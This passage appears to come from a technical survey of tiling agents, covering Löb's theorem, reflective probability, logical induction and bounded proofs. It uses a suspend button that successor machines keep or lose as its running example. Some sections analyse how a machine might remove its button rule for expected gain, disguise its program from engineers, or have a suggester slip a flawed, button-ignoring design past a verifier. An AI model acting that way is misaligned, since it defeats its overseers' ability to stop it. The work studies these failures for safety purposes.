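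A line of machines that used these theories could delegate the lever forever without all of them procrastinating, because if the lever won't move, no machine could prove that it will. The work might become enormous, though, because machine n has to rule out every p up to n to use its axiom. For each p that encodes a proof that something exists, the machine has to find that thing, and the search is finite but may be astronomically long.

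The method fails for 2-consistency. Pakhomov and Walsh prove that no program can list an endless sequence of 2-consistent theories, each of which proves the next 2-consistent. Suppose there were one. A 2-consistent theory is consistent with every true statement of the form "for every number there is a number such that a checkable condition holds". One such truth is that every later theory in the sequence proves the next one 2-consistent. The first theory also proves that the second is 2-consistent, so the claim that a sequence of this kind begins at the second theory is consistent. EA can carry out this reasoning, so EA plus "there is such a sequence" proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, that combination is inconsistent, so no such sequence exists.

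Montalbán and Shavrukov independently asked whether sequences that no program can list do better. Łełyk and Walsh studied a general version of the question and found that the answer depends on how one encodes the sequence in arithmetic. Some encodings permit an endless sequence of 2-consistent theories, but a machine that must compute its successor's axioms from a number can't use a sequence that no program can produce.

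| What each theory proves about the next | Is an endless, computable sequence possible? | Example of a claim that a parent can then accept |
|---|---|---|
| It is consistent | Yes, and all the theories can be sound | Every machine obeys the button (H*) |
| It is 1-consistent | Yes, and all the theories can be 1-consistent | Some machine eventually pulls the lever |
| It is 2-consistent | Not if the theories themselves are 2-consistent | The lever eventually stays down for good |
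| Every sentence it proves is true | Yes, but every theory proves something false | Any claim at all, including some false ones |

Pakhomov and Walsh point out that all known endless sequences consist of artificial theories. The theories that mathematicians actually use seem to be linearly ordered by strength, with no infinite descent. An engineer can still give a machine an artificial theory if it works.

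### Safe for κ more ticks

Fallenstein also found a method that lets every generation use the same theory. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff included it in their 2013 paper as *parametric polymorphism*, a programming term for code that works on any type of data. In this method, the proof has to work for any value of a parameter.

Add to the language of T a constant κ, which stands for a natural number that the theory doesn't specify. The theory Tκ has the axioms of T and, for every formula φ(κ), the axiom:

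*If κ > 0 and Tκ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).*

A parent can therefore accept its successor's conclusion about κ, but only after lowering κ by one.

To apply this to the button, suppose that each machine acts for one tick. Its action is a motor command or silence, plus a choice of which machine acts at the next tick. Let S(n) be the statement that no machine in the line violates H at any tick up to n, whatever anyone does with the button. The machine acting at tick t takes an action only if Tκ proves that the action leads to S(t + κ), meaning that the line stays safe for κ more ticks. If it has no such proof, it stays silent and switches itself off.

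A parent acting at tick t can then approve a successor that follows the same rule:

1. At tick t + 1, the successor either switches itself off, which is safe, or takes an action that Tκ proves will lead to S(t + 1 + κ).
2. If κ > 0, the new axiom gives S(t + 1 + (κ − 1)), which is S(t + κ).
3. If κ = 0, then S(t + κ) is just S(t), which concerns no tick after the present one. The parent can verify it by checking its own command.
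4. So S(t + κ) holds in either case.

The extra tick that the successor needs cancels the one that the parent loses by lowering κ. The successor can repeat the argument at tick t + 1 with the same theory and the same program.

Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because the axiom is conditional on κ > 0, which Tκ can't prove. If Tκ could prove it, Tκ would prove its own consistency.

Tκ is consistent if the axioms of T are true. If we read κ as 0, the new axioms are vacuously true. If all the axioms are true when we read κ as n, then everything Tκ proves is true on that reading, so the new axioms are true when we read κ as n + 1. By induction, all the axioms are true for every value of κ, so Tκ cannot prove a contradiction.

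A proof in Tκ therefore covers every value of κ at once. Suppose a design obeys the button for a million ticks and then ignores it. A machine can't approve this design on the grounds that κ is small, because Tκ would have to prove that κ is less than a million, and its axioms are also true when κ is a million. A designer who trusts T can conclude that whatever the machines approve is safe for n more ticks, for every n. Since H* is a safety property, that amounts to H*.

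The machine itself can't draw this conclusion by the same route, because it has proved S(t + κ) for a κ it has no information about. Compared with Fallenstein's endless sequence, the method allows exact copies and old backups, but the parent proves a weaker statement about them.

Liveness properties don't fit the method, because of line 3. Suppose the machine has to prove that the lever gets pulled by tick t + κ. If κ is 0, somebody has to pull it now. A machine with this rule therefore always pulls the lever itself instead of leaving the job to its successor. This avoids the procrastination paradox, but it prevents the machine from starting any task that only its successors can finish.

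In *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015), Fallenstein and the computer scientist Ramana Kumar used a related technique to implement a principle of the form "if φ is provable, then φ" in HOL4, a program that checks proofs in higher-order logic. They assumed that a large cardinal exists and used this assumption to build a model of HOL inside HOL. HOL's rules are sound, so if φ is provable, it is true in the model. To complete the argument, their software constructs a proof, for each φ, that φ means the same inside the model as outside it.

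This does not conflict with Löb's theorem, because "provable" in the principle means provable in HOL without the large cardinal. To handle a line of successors, Fallenstein and Kumar assume an endless hierarchy of large cardinals, which supports a version of the κ method that they call *model polymorphism*. When an agent relies on its successor's proofs, those proofs then assume one cardinal fewer than the agent's own.

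For H*, these assumptions are much stronger than necessary. A consistency statement would be enough, and it would not require a model of the whole logic. The HOL work is useful because a computer has checked its reasoning, and plausible informal arguments about self-trust have often turned out to be inconsistent.

### Successors that need only beat a fallback

So far, every machine in this section has needed a proof of absolute safety. The suggester-verifier agents of Fallenstein and Soares need only a proof that an action is at least as good as a fallback. Such an agent can build another of the same kind without predicting what it will do, provided that the agent can prove the right facts about the world. Soares reduces these facts to four conditions, stated for causal graphs. In his model, an agent is a node that turns observations into actions, and it builds a successor by determining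 which program runs at another node. If T is the parent's theory and T′ the successor's, T must prove that:

- every action of the successor is either its fallback action or one that T′ proves to be at least as good;
- the successor's fallback has at least as much expected utility as the parent's;
- whatever T′ proves is true;
- the parent's action installs the successor's program at the intended node with probability 1.

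The parent's proof considers each of the successor's possible observations in turn. After each one, the successor takes either its fallback action or an action that T′ proves is no worse, and the third condition guarantees that what T′ proves here is true. Averaged over the observations, the successor therefore does at least as well as its own fallback, and hence at least as well as the parent's fallback.

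Soares shows that three of the conditions depend on the successor's code and on the structure of the world. His example is Botworld, a simulated grid in which robots carry processors and can build other robots. He gives the graph a node for every square at every step, and nodes for the ticks of each robot's processor. A robot that knows the rules well enough can prove which program will run in its own body at the next step, or in a robot it builds.

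The third condition is the soundness schema again, which cannot be derived from facts about the grid. Löb's theorem rules it out if T′ is the same theory as T. Tiling in causal graphs therefore has to be combined with the methods described above, because the parent still needs a weaker T′ or a claim simple enough for an endless sequence.

Fallenstein and Soares show how to make the comparison with a fallback simple enough. They give the agent a utility between 0 and 1 at each future tick and discount later ticks so that the total is finite. For every tick n, the action's discounted utility up to n, plus the maximum discounted utility possible after n, must be at least the fallback's discounted utility over any finite stretch. If the expected utilities are computable, this condition is a Π₁ sentence, even though it is equivalent to a comparison of infinite sums. An agent that uses a sound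 endless sequence of theories can therefore rely on its successor's proofs of this sentence.

Neither paper discusses a suspend button, but we can apply the result to H*. Let the utility at a tick be 1 if no machine in the line has violated H so far, and 0 otherwise. If the fallback is to stay silent and build nothing from now on, it scores 1 at every tick, which is the highest possible score. An action can match that score only if the probability of a violation is zero, so in the deterministic example world, the agent approves an action only if it proves that no violation will follow.

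Soares later relaxes the fourth condition, since a cosmic ray or another agent could interfere with the installation. The parent then only has to show that trying to install the successor is worth it on average, assuming the successor uses its fallback. Suppose the parent's fallback is worth 0.5, the successor's is worth 0.6, and the installation fails 1 per cent of the time, in which case the outcome is worth 0. Trying is then worth 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.594, which is more than 0.5, so the parent may go ahead.

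The same relaxation helps much less with the suspend button. Suppose installing the successor has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a machine that ignores the button. The parent's fallback, doing nothing, scores a perfect 1, so any such risk makes building the successor the worse option, and the parent refuses. If cosmic rays can corrupt the parent's own memory, however, the fallback isn't perfectly safe either. The parent may then build a successor that it can prove is no more likely to fail than itself, which is probably as much as anyone can ask of real hardware.

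### Logics in which Löb's theorem cannot be derived

A more radical idea is to change the logic so that Löb's theorem no longer follows. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) does this for logics of belief and knowledge, where □φ means that an agent believes or knows φ, not that a theory proves it. The proof of Löb's theorem then requires self-referring sentences and an agent that accepts every theorem of the logic, draws the consequences of what it accepts, and believes that it believes whatever it believes. Ahrenbach shows that several standard logics meet all four conditions once they allow self-reference. Those logics also have an axiom that knowledge is true or that beliefs are consistent, so allowing self-reference makes them inconsistent.

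Ahrenbach's two logics drop the last requirement, so an agent can believe something without believing that it believes it. In one logic, the agent believes φ only if its beliefs do not rule out that it knows φ. In the other, which is weaker, only its knowledge must not rule this out. Both keep the axioms that whatever the agent knows is true and that it never believes a contradiction.

A parent that relies on proofs can't drop the corresponding principle, □φ → □□φ, because a computer can check a proof and T can describe the check.

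Removing the principle isn't enough, even for knowledge. Let λ be the sentence "the agent does not know λ". It has the same form as Ahrenbach's example of self-reference, with knowledge in place of belief.

1. If the agent knows λ, then λ is true, so the agent does not know λ.
2. So the agent does not know λ.
3. That is what λ says, so λ is a theorem.
4. The agent knows every theorem, so it knows λ, which contradicts line 2.

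The philosopher Richard Montague published essentially this argument in 1963. It never uses the principle that Ahrenbach drops.

Ahrenbach's own example, which is about belief, causes the same trouble. Let μ be the sentence "the agent does not believe μ".

1. If the agent knows μ, then it believes μ, because it believes whatever it knows. But μ is then also true, so the agent does not believe μ. Hence the agent does not know μ.
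2. Line 1 is a theorem, so the agent knows, and therefore believes, that it does not know μ.
3. Its knowledge and its beliefs both rule out that it knows μ, so in either logic it does not believe μ.
4. That is what μ says, so μ is a theorem and the agent knows it, which contradicts line 1.

Keeping the logics consistent would require excluding sentences like λ and μ, and Ahrenbach argues that a logic without self-reference is unsuitable for human-like agents. Excluding them also wouldn't help a parent much, because beliefs need not be true in either logic. The parent still can't conclude that y will stop when someone presses the button just because its successor believes H*(y).

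## Using probabilities instead of proofs

The parents described so far build a successor only if they have a proof about it. Engineers rarely require proof. They accept a bridge if the chance of collapse is low enough, and a parent could likewise build y if it gives H*(y) a probability of at least 99.99%. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning.

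The proof of Löb's theorem repeatedly infers □ψ from □(φ → ψ) and □φ. This step can fail if □φ means "the system gives φ a probability above 99%". If the system gives φ → ψ and φ each slightly less than a 1% chance of being false, it may give ψ almost a 2% chance of being false, which puts ψ below the threshold. The proof then no longer works, so Löb's theorem is no longer an obstacle for the parent. However, doubts add up in the same way over a long line of successors, which causes problems later.

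### What a system can know about its own probabilities

Let P(φ) be the probability that a system assigns to the sentence φ, and let the system's language include a symbol for P, so that the system can reason about its own probabilities. Let G be a sentence that is true exactly when the system assigns G a probability below 30%.

If the system knew its own probabilities exactly, it could not consistently give G any probability. If P(G) were below 0.3, G would be true, and the system would know this and give G probability 1. If P(G) were 0.3 or more, G would be false, and the system would know this and give G probability 0.

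In 2013, Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz showed that a system can avoid the contradiction if it knows its own probabilities to within any margin, but not exactly. Their *reflection principle* applies to every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

*If a < P(φ) < b, then the system gives probability 1 to the statement "a < P(φ) < b".*

By the argument just given, the principle still rules out every value of P(G) except exactly 0.3. The system then assigns probability 1 to P(G) lying between 0.299 and 0.301, or in any narrower interval around 0.3. But it assigns a probability of only 30% to P(G) being below 0.3, because G is the statement that P(G) is below 0.3.

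MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents the result as a loophole in Tarski's 1936 theorem that a sufficiently expressive language cannot define truth for its own sentences. Yudkowsky's post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* adds that the proof uses a fixed-point theorem, which shows that a suitable P exists but not how to compute it. No parent could therefore run such a system.

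A parent would also have to believe that a successor using the same P has sensible probabilities. The post *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows that it can't believe this in full. The system has to give probability zero to the claim that P both obeys the laws of probability and satisfies the reflection principle. A short argument for this uses the sentence K, "you assign me less than 100%":

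1. If P(K) were below 1, the system would by the reflection principle be certain that P(K) is below 1. That is what K says, so P(K) would be 1 after all. Hence P(K) = 1.
2. The system can follow line 1 itself if it assumes that P obeys the laws of probability and the reflection principle. On that assumption, P(K) = 1, so K is false.
3. The system is certain of K, so it must give the assumption probability zero.

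The same sentence shows why Löb's theorem doesn't return if we raise the threshold to exactly 100%. Certainties can be combined without losing any probability, but Löb's argument also requires a system that is certain of φ to be certain that it is certain of φ. This system doesn't meet that requirement, because it is certain of K and also certain that it is not certain of K.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had helped find the reflection principle, but in their 2013 tiling paper they could not build a tiling agent from it. The paper extends their results to expected utility only crudely and leaves open which decision rule a self-modifying probabilistic agent should use.

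### Trusting one's own later beliefs

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI published a method for assigning probabilities to sentences that a computer can run. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) is a shorter account that explains the method as a stock market. Each sentence has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price on day n is the system's probability for the sentence on that day. Meanwhile, a theorem prover works through the consequences of a theory, here T, and settles more and more sentences.

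The system is a *logical inductor* if no trader using a reasonably fast program can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited loss. If the prices persistently missed a pattern that a fast program could find, some trader could make unlimited profits from it. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a computable logical inductor exists for any such theory.

The probability that a logical inductor assigns to a sentence converges to 1 if T proves the sentence, to 0 if T refutes it, and to a value strictly between 0 and 1 if T does neither. A parent reasoning only in T had to refuse the harmless successor s₀ because H*(s₀) is equivalent to Con(T). If T proves neither its own consistency nor its own inconsistency, the probability of H*(s₀) converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, so a parent that only requires the probability to exceed a threshold might accept s₀. However,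 the definition of a logical inductor doesn't guarantee that the probability will be high enough.

*Logical Induction* also contains a theorem about self-trust. It applies to any list of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on that a fast program can write out, with a later day f(n) chosen for each n. When the inductor conditions, on day n, on its probability for φₙ being above 95% on day f(n), it gives φₙ a probability of at least 95%, up to an error that shrinks to zero as n grows.

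The theorem replaces the sharp condition "above 95%" with a weight that rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the later price passes the threshold. This is necessary because of self-referential sentences such as "the inductor's price for this sentence on day f(n) will be below 50%". If the inductor learned that its later price would be 50% or more, it could conclude that the sentence was false, so it should not adopt that price. In this example, where the threshold is 50%, the later price will be so close to 50% that the weight is almost zero.

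This is very close to what the direct proof needed. The sentence φₙ can be "the machine that the successor proposes on day f(n) satisfies H*", which the parent can write down without knowing what that machine will be. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent the parent from relying on the later verdict.

But the theorem covers only large enough n, and a parent has to decide on some particular day. *Logical Induction* defines convergence in the usual way, so for every margin of error there is a day N after which the prices stay within it, but N can be arbitrarily large. If we replace an inductor's prices for the first million days with nonsense, including a price of 99.99% for H*(ℓ), the result is still a logical inductor, because a trader can win only a finite amount in a million days. A parent that consulted it on day 1,000 would build the lever-puller. Demski and colleagues likewise write that an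 inductor's early beliefs "can be almost anything".

The theorem is also limited to the inductor's own later prices, so it covers a successor that continues the same calculation on a faster computer, but not one that forms its beliefs by a new and better method. The parent would need some other reason to think the new method is at least as accurate as the old one before relying on it.

### Approving successors by expected value

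Abram Demski still works on tiling but has lost interest in the Löbian approach. He expects probabilistic results to be strong enough, with solutions that look less suspicious than the logical ones, and he thinks maximising expected value is a better description of an agent. He also objects to the aim of proving a safety condition for every action. He would rather prove safety properties of the whole system, show that they tile under the most reasonable assumptions possible, and then check what happens if those assumptions are not quite true. He thinks Löb-like reasoning may still be important for cooperation between agents.

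In *Understanding Trust*, one stage of an agent trusts another if the first does not prefer to modify the second. The agent's *policy* gives an action for every possible observation. A self-modifying action fixes in advance what the agent will do on some other observation. The question is whether an agent that maximises expected utility ever has a reason to take such an action.

Ordinary expected utility maximisers sometimes have reason to rewrite themselves. For example, a perfect predictor might toss a fair coin. After heads, it asks the agent for $10. After tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth $45 on average. But once the agent has seen heads, paying would only lose it $10, so an agent that updates on what it sees will refuse. Such an agent would gain by rewriting itself before the toss so that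 it pays after heads.

Demski and colleagues therefore use *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. A UDT agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before making the observation, so it pays the $10 without rewriting itself.

The tiling proof is very short for a version of UDT that chooses its whole policy at once. For any policy that involves self-modification, there is another with the same outward behaviour and no self-modification. If the world is *fair*, meaning that the agent's success depends only on its outward behaviour, the second policy is just as good, so the agent has no reason to prefer the first. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because one large calculation settles everything in advance, leaving no later decision for the agent to trust, and because no powerful agent could work like that in practice.

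The other version chooses one action at a time and can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and otherwise nothing. If it thinks that it will probably press red on the other occasion, it presses red. An agent in this position would gain from a self-modification that forced it to press green, so the theorem has to exclude such cases. It makes five assumptions:

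- **Limited self-modification.** Each self-modification changes the response to exactly one other observation, and it can't force a further self-modification.
- **Fairness.** Forcing a later action is worth the same as an outwardly identical step that changes nothing, given that the agent would take the later action anyway.
- **Knowledge of the decision rule.** The agent is certain that it will choose by UDT on every observation, although it need not know which action UDT will recommend.
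- **Coordination.** The agent is certain that its later choice will also belong to the best combination of present and later actions.
- **Faith in the best choice.** If the agent learns only that its later action will be the one from the best combination, it expects at least as much utility as that combination would give.

The proof compares a self-modification with the best ordinary action:

1. By fairness, the self-modification is worth the same as an ordinary action now together with the forced action later.
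2. No such pair is worth more than the best pair.
3. By faith in the best choice, the best pair is worth no more than the best ordinary action now, followed by whichever later action belongs to the best pair.
4. By coordination and knowledge of the decision rule, the agent will choose that later action anyway.
5. So the self-modification is worth no more than the best ordinary action.

Unlike the first theorem, this one lets the agent trust a later choice that it can't predict. Demski and colleagues acknowledge that the agent has to form expectations about its own expectations, which requires something like Christiano's reflective probabilities, and those can't be computed. They also consider the fifth assumption rather strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

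*Tiling Without Omniscience* tries to weaken this assumption. If the agent misjudges the value of its later choice by at most ε, the conclusion is also off by at most ε. The paper then gives conditions under which a learning agent's average error goes to zero in the long run. One variant replaces some assumptions about the structure of the problem with a requirement that the agent explore, trying out actions to learn their value.

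### Keeping the utility function but not the button

H* does not appear in any of these results. To see whether they protect it, suppose a machine earns utility by working and has a built-in rule that keeps its motors off while the button is down. There is a 10% chance that somebody will press the button. Continuing to work after the press would earn the machine 50 units of utility, and removing the rule would lose it 1 unit. Removing the rule has an expected gain of 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 4 units, so the machine removes the rule.

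The tiling theorem doesn't prevent this, because it assumes the machine is certain that it will choose by UDT, and under the built-in rule it doesn't do so while the button is down. If the designers leave out the rule and let UDT choose the response to the button, the assumptions may all hold. But the machine then keeps working when the button is pressed, and has no need to modify itself. Demski and colleagues warn that a desirable property doesn't usually tile in isolation, because everything that the tiling argument relies on has to persist too.

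An agent whose utility gives it no reason to ignore the button may still have no reason to keep it. Under the theorem, the agent never *strictly* prefers to modify itself, but it may be indifferent. If it is sure that nobody will press the button, designs with and without a working button are worth the same to it, and it may choose the one without. The theorem also covers only modifications that change a single response, whereas a new machine may respond differently to everything.

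Fairness is also an awkward assumption for a suspend button. An engineer might sensibly press the button after reading a machine's program and finding something alarming. Success then depends on the program's text as well as on how the machine behaves, and fairness rules out any dependence on the text. An agent in this situation might gain by rewriting itself into a program that behaves the same but looks better to the engineer.

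The designers could subtract a penalty from the agent's utility whenever a machine ignores the button, but the agent would weigh the penalty against other things. If a violation costs a million units and a new design promises an extra 200, the agent will accept the design as long as it adds less than 0.02% to the risk of a violation. (Utility functions built specifically for shutdown come up later, with the agent's other goals.)

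Long-run averages, as in *Tiling Without Omniscience*, are also a poor fit for H*. A line of machines could ignore the button at ticks 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and so on. The average error would go to zero even though the failures never stop, but H* would fail at tick 10. An agent that has to explore may also build a machine without a button to learn what it does.

### A suggester that knows more than the verifier

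Probabilities depend on what the reasoner knows, and the two parts of a suggester-verifier agent may know different things. In an example from the 2013 tiling paper, an agent accepts any plan with an expected payoff above $20. One plan pays $50 if a coin has landed heads and $10 if it has landed tails. The verifier hasn't seen the coin, so it values the plan at $30 (the paper gives $25) and accepts it. But if the suggester has seen the coin and proposes the plan only after tails, the agent gets $10 every time it follows the plan.

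The verifier used the correct probability of heads for the coin, but it needed the probability of heads *given that the suggester proposed the plan*, which is zero.

The same thing can happen with the suspend button. Suppose a design connects the button to the motors through a relay, and one relay in a hundred is faulty. The verifier can't identify the faulty relays, so it calculates a 99% chance that the button will work, which passes its threshold of 98%. The suggester can identify them, and it proposes the design only when the available relay is faulty. Every machine the agent builds this way ignores the button, although the verifier correctly calculated 99% for each one.

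If the agent considers only one relay, the overall danger is still 1%, because in the other 99% of cases the suggester proposes nothing and the agent builds nothing. The danger grows when the suggester has many designs to choose from. If each of 100 designs has an independent 1% chance of a hidden flaw, the chance that at least one is flawed is about 63%. With 1,000 designs it is above 99.99%, so a suggester that looks for a flawed design will almost certainly find one, and the verifier will pass it.

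A simple inequality shows how strict the verifier would have to be:

P(y fails, given that the suggester proposes y) ≤ P(y fails) / P(the suggester proposes y).

If the suggester proposes a design in half of all cases, a 1% chance of failure can rise to 2% at most. If it proposes the design in only 1% of cases, a 1% chance of failure can become a certainty, as it did with the relay. A suggester that picks one design out of billions proposes any given design very rarely, so the verifier would need a bound on the chance of failure far below one in a billion.

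A proof of H*(y) doesn't have this weakness. It covers every history, so there is no bad case for the suggester to pick out. The chance of failure in the inequality is zero, and it stays zero whatever we divide it by. But if T contains the false premise that relays always work, a suggester that knows they can fail can exploit that premise just as it exploited the verifier's ignorance.

The verifier could estimate the probability that the button works given that this suggester proposed this design. It would then need to predict which designs the suggester proposes in which circumstances, which is hard because the suggester may be far more intelligent. A logical inductor could learn from experience instead. If proposed designs fail more often than their prices imply, a trader can profit by betting against them until the prices fall. But this correction depends on observing failures, and even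 one machine that ignores the button may be too dangerous.

### Small risks over many generations

Suppose that each generation has a 0.01% chance of producing a machine that ignores the button, independently of the others. That risk seems acceptable for one generation. Over 10,000 generations, the chance that every machine obeys the button is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. If the line of successors never ends, the button will almost certainly fail at some point.

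To keep the total risk bounded, each generation has to be safer than the one before. The designers can set a risk limit for the whole line and require each parent to use only part of what is left. If the first generation may use half of the limit, the second a quarter and the third an eighth, the total never exceeds the limit, however long the line. This holds even if the failures aren't independent, because the chance of at least one failure is never more than the sum of their separate chances.

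| Permitted risk in generation n | Risk in generation 100 | Sum of the risks over 10,000 generations | Sum over an endless line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% every time | 1 in 10,000 | 100% (about 63% chance of failure if independent) | Unbounded |
| 0.01% divided by n | 1 in a million | About 0.1% | Unbounded |
| 0.006% divided by n² | 6 in a billion | Just under 0.01% | Just under 0.01% |
| 0.01% divided by 2ⁿ | About 8 in 10³⁵ | 0.01% | 0.01% |

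Halving the budget is simple to state but hopeless to carry out. By generation 100, a parent would have to rule out a failure with odds of less than one in 10³⁴, and no physical component is that reliable. Dividing by n² is much gentler and keeps the total bounded as well, but the permitted risk still goes to zero. Designers who know how many generations they need could divide the budget equally, and a risk of one in 100 million for each of 10,000 generations adds up to 0.01%. (Nayebi's error bounds belong with such limits on the time horizon, the subject of the next section.)

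A budget helps only if the machines estimate their risks correctly. *Logical Induction* also proves that if an inductor assigns a probability close to 80% to infinitely many sentences, then about 80% of them are true in the long run, provided that the proportion converges. But the theorem applies only to sentences that the theory can decide. H*(s₀) isn't one of them, and undecidable sentences like it were a reason for turning to probabilities.

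The proportion may also never settle. *Logical Induction* gives an example in which sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in each cluster are either all true or all false, depending on a digit of π that nobody can calculate in time. A good reasoner gives each sentence 50%, but looks badly calibrated after a cluster of a billion true sentences. Machines that share a component can form clusters in the same way. If 1,000 generations use the same relay circuit and all of them suspend when the button is pressed, the designers have learned something about that circuit, but not much about the next circuit.

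Shared doubts have the advantage of not adding up across generations. T proves that if T is consistent, M(T) satisfies H*, so anyone whose probabilities respect that proof must give H*(M(T)) at least as much probability as Con(T). A parent that is 99.99% sure that T is consistent can be at least 99.99% sure that M(T) and all its descendants will obey the button, even over 10,000 generations, because they all depend on the same assumption. The parent still needs a risk budget for physical faults that arise separately in each new machine, such as a badly soldered wire.

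## Limiting proof length and time horizon

Löb's theorem concerns proofs of any length, and most of them are far too long for any machine to read. The formula □φ means only that a proof of φ exists. Suppose the designers let the successor use only proofs of at most k symbols, and write □ₖφ for "φ has a proof in T of at most k symbols". For any particular k, such as a million, T proves □ₖφ → φ for every sentence φ.

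The crudest way to prove □ₖφ → φ is to check every string of up to k symbols. If one of them is a proof of φ, then T proves φ and therefore the implication. If none is, T can confirm that by finishing the search, and the implication holds because □ₖφ is false. Löb's argument doesn't block this proof because it relies on the step from □φ to □□φ. That step can fail under a length limit, since confirming a proof of k symbols may itself take a proof of more than k symbols.

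Let Mₖ be the machine M(T), which builds only what it can prove safe in T, with its proofs limited to k symbols. For each fixed k, T proves H*(Mₖ) without assuming its own consistency. For example, suppose the successor s₀ builds the lever-puller ℓ if it finds a proof that ℓ is safe, but stops searching once it has checked all proofs of up to k symbols. T can then prove that s₀ is harmless, because a proof in T can go through the same search and show that it fails.

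Checking every string is infeasible in practice. A string of 100 bits holds only about twelve characters of text, too few for any useful proof, yet there are 2¹⁰⁰ such strings, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A computer that checked a billion per second would need 40 trillion years to get through them.

Much shorter proofs exist. Every line of a proof of n symbols has at most n symbols. T can't define truth for all of its sentences at once, but if T is Peano arithmetic or ZFC, it can define truth for sentences up to a given length. T can then show by induction that every line of such a proof is true, so no such proof ends in 0 = 1. The logician Pavel Pudlák studied the length of proofs of these finite consistency statements in the 1980s. For theories such as Peano arithmetic, the length of the shortest proof that no contradiction has a proof of n symbols grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

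### Passing on an equal limit

The parent's proof still gets longer as the successor's limit rises, and the parent has a limit too. Suppose proving H*(Mₖ) takes k² symbols. A parent with a limit of 10¹² can then approve a successor with a limit of a million, which can approve one with a limit of 1,000, which can approve one with a limit of 31. If the proof took only k + 1,000 symbols, the same parent could start a line of about a billion generations. For the line to continue forever, the proof of H*(Mₖ) would have to fit within k symbols, at least for some k.

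Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, meet the same difficulty with programs that read each other's code and search for proofs about each other. One of their examples shows that proving that a search fails can take more work than carrying out the search. A version of this example for the button is a machine that searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it satisfies H*. If it finds one, it pulls the lever at every tick, whatever the button shows. Otherwise it stays silent forever and builds nothing.

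If T is consistent, this machine is harmless. If it found a proof, it would violate H, T could prove the violation by simulating the machine, and T would be inconsistent. T can prove that the machine is harmless by going through the failed search, but that proof must have more than k symbols, or the machine would have found it. A parent with limit k therefore has to refuse the machine, although a parent with a higher limit can accept it.

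This example doesn't settle whether Mₖ can approve another Mₖ, because it isn't an Mₖ itself. The limited version of s₀ is closer to one. A proof that this version is safe shows that T has no proof of H*(ℓ) with at most k symbols. A proof of a contradiction in T could be extended to a proof of H*(ℓ) in a few more lines, so the safety proof also shows that T has no proof of a contradiction up to a length slightly below k symbols.

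So if equal limits can be passed on, T must be able to prove its own consistency up to about n symbols in a proof of about n symbols. Duclaux and colleagues call this the *bounded consistency problem* and say that, as far as they know, whether T can do it is an open question. Harvey Friedman and Pudlák showed that the proof needs at least n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε above zero, which doesn't rule out proofs much shorter than n symbols. Even such a proof might not be enough for the parent, which must establish that y obeys the button in every history, however long.

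### One proof for every limit

A version of Löb's theorem for limited proofs rules out a single proof that covers all limits, with k as a variable. Such a proof would spare the parent from needing longer proofs for higher limits. If it had 10,000 symbols, applying it to k = 10¹² would add little more than the 40 binary digits needed to write k. Machines with equal limits could then approve each other forever.

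The first such version comes from Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. Let φ[k] be a statement about a number k. As Duclaux and colleagues restate the theorem:

*Suppose T proves, in a single proof, that □ₖφ[k] → φ[k] for every k above some k₁. Then there is a k₂ such that φ[k] has a proof of at most k symbols for every k above k₂.*

Critch allows a more general limit f(k) in place of k, provided that a program can compute f and that f grows fast enough. T must be able to express every computable function and to write the number k in roughly log k symbols. Length means the number of symbols, because a proof with three lines could still be too long for any computer to store. T must also be able to confirm its own proofs without using too many symbols. Critch assumed that the number of symbols needed to confirm a proof is proportional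 to the proof's length. For a version of Peano arithmetic, Duclaux and colleagues instead prove a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, which is still enough for the theorem. The proof of that bound takes up about 96,000 of the 159,000 lines in their computer-checked formalisation.

To apply the theorem to the button, let φ[k] be the statement "neither ℓ nor any descendant of ℓ violates H in its first k ticks". T refutes φ[k] for every k of 4 or more. For each particular k, T also proves □ₖφ[k] → φ[k]. If T proved this implication for all k in a single proof, then by the theorem it would also prove φ[k] for all large k, and would be inconsistent. The parent therefore needs a separate proof for each limit that its successor's limited proofs are right, even if it trusts them only about a limited number of ticks.

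Löb's theorem can also help machines stop. Suppose two cranes are carrying a beam that would fall if only one of them stopped. After the suspend button is pressed, each crane therefore stops only if it has already found a proof, of at most k symbols, that the other will stop too. For large enough k, both cranes stop, even though each seems to have to wait for the other. If there is a short proof that both stop, each crane finds it and stops. This conditional is the premise of the theorem, which then implies that both stop.

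This adapts Critch's main example from the prisoner's dilemma to a building site. He reports that he had seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists asked about the original, and that all of them got it wrong at first. The theorem applies only when k is large enough. As a rough illustration, suppose a proof has log₂ k symbols and confirming it takes (log₂ k)¹⁶ symbols. The second number falls below k only when k reaches about 3 × 10³². For smaller k, the theorem doesn't guarantee that either crane will stop.

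### Checking every state

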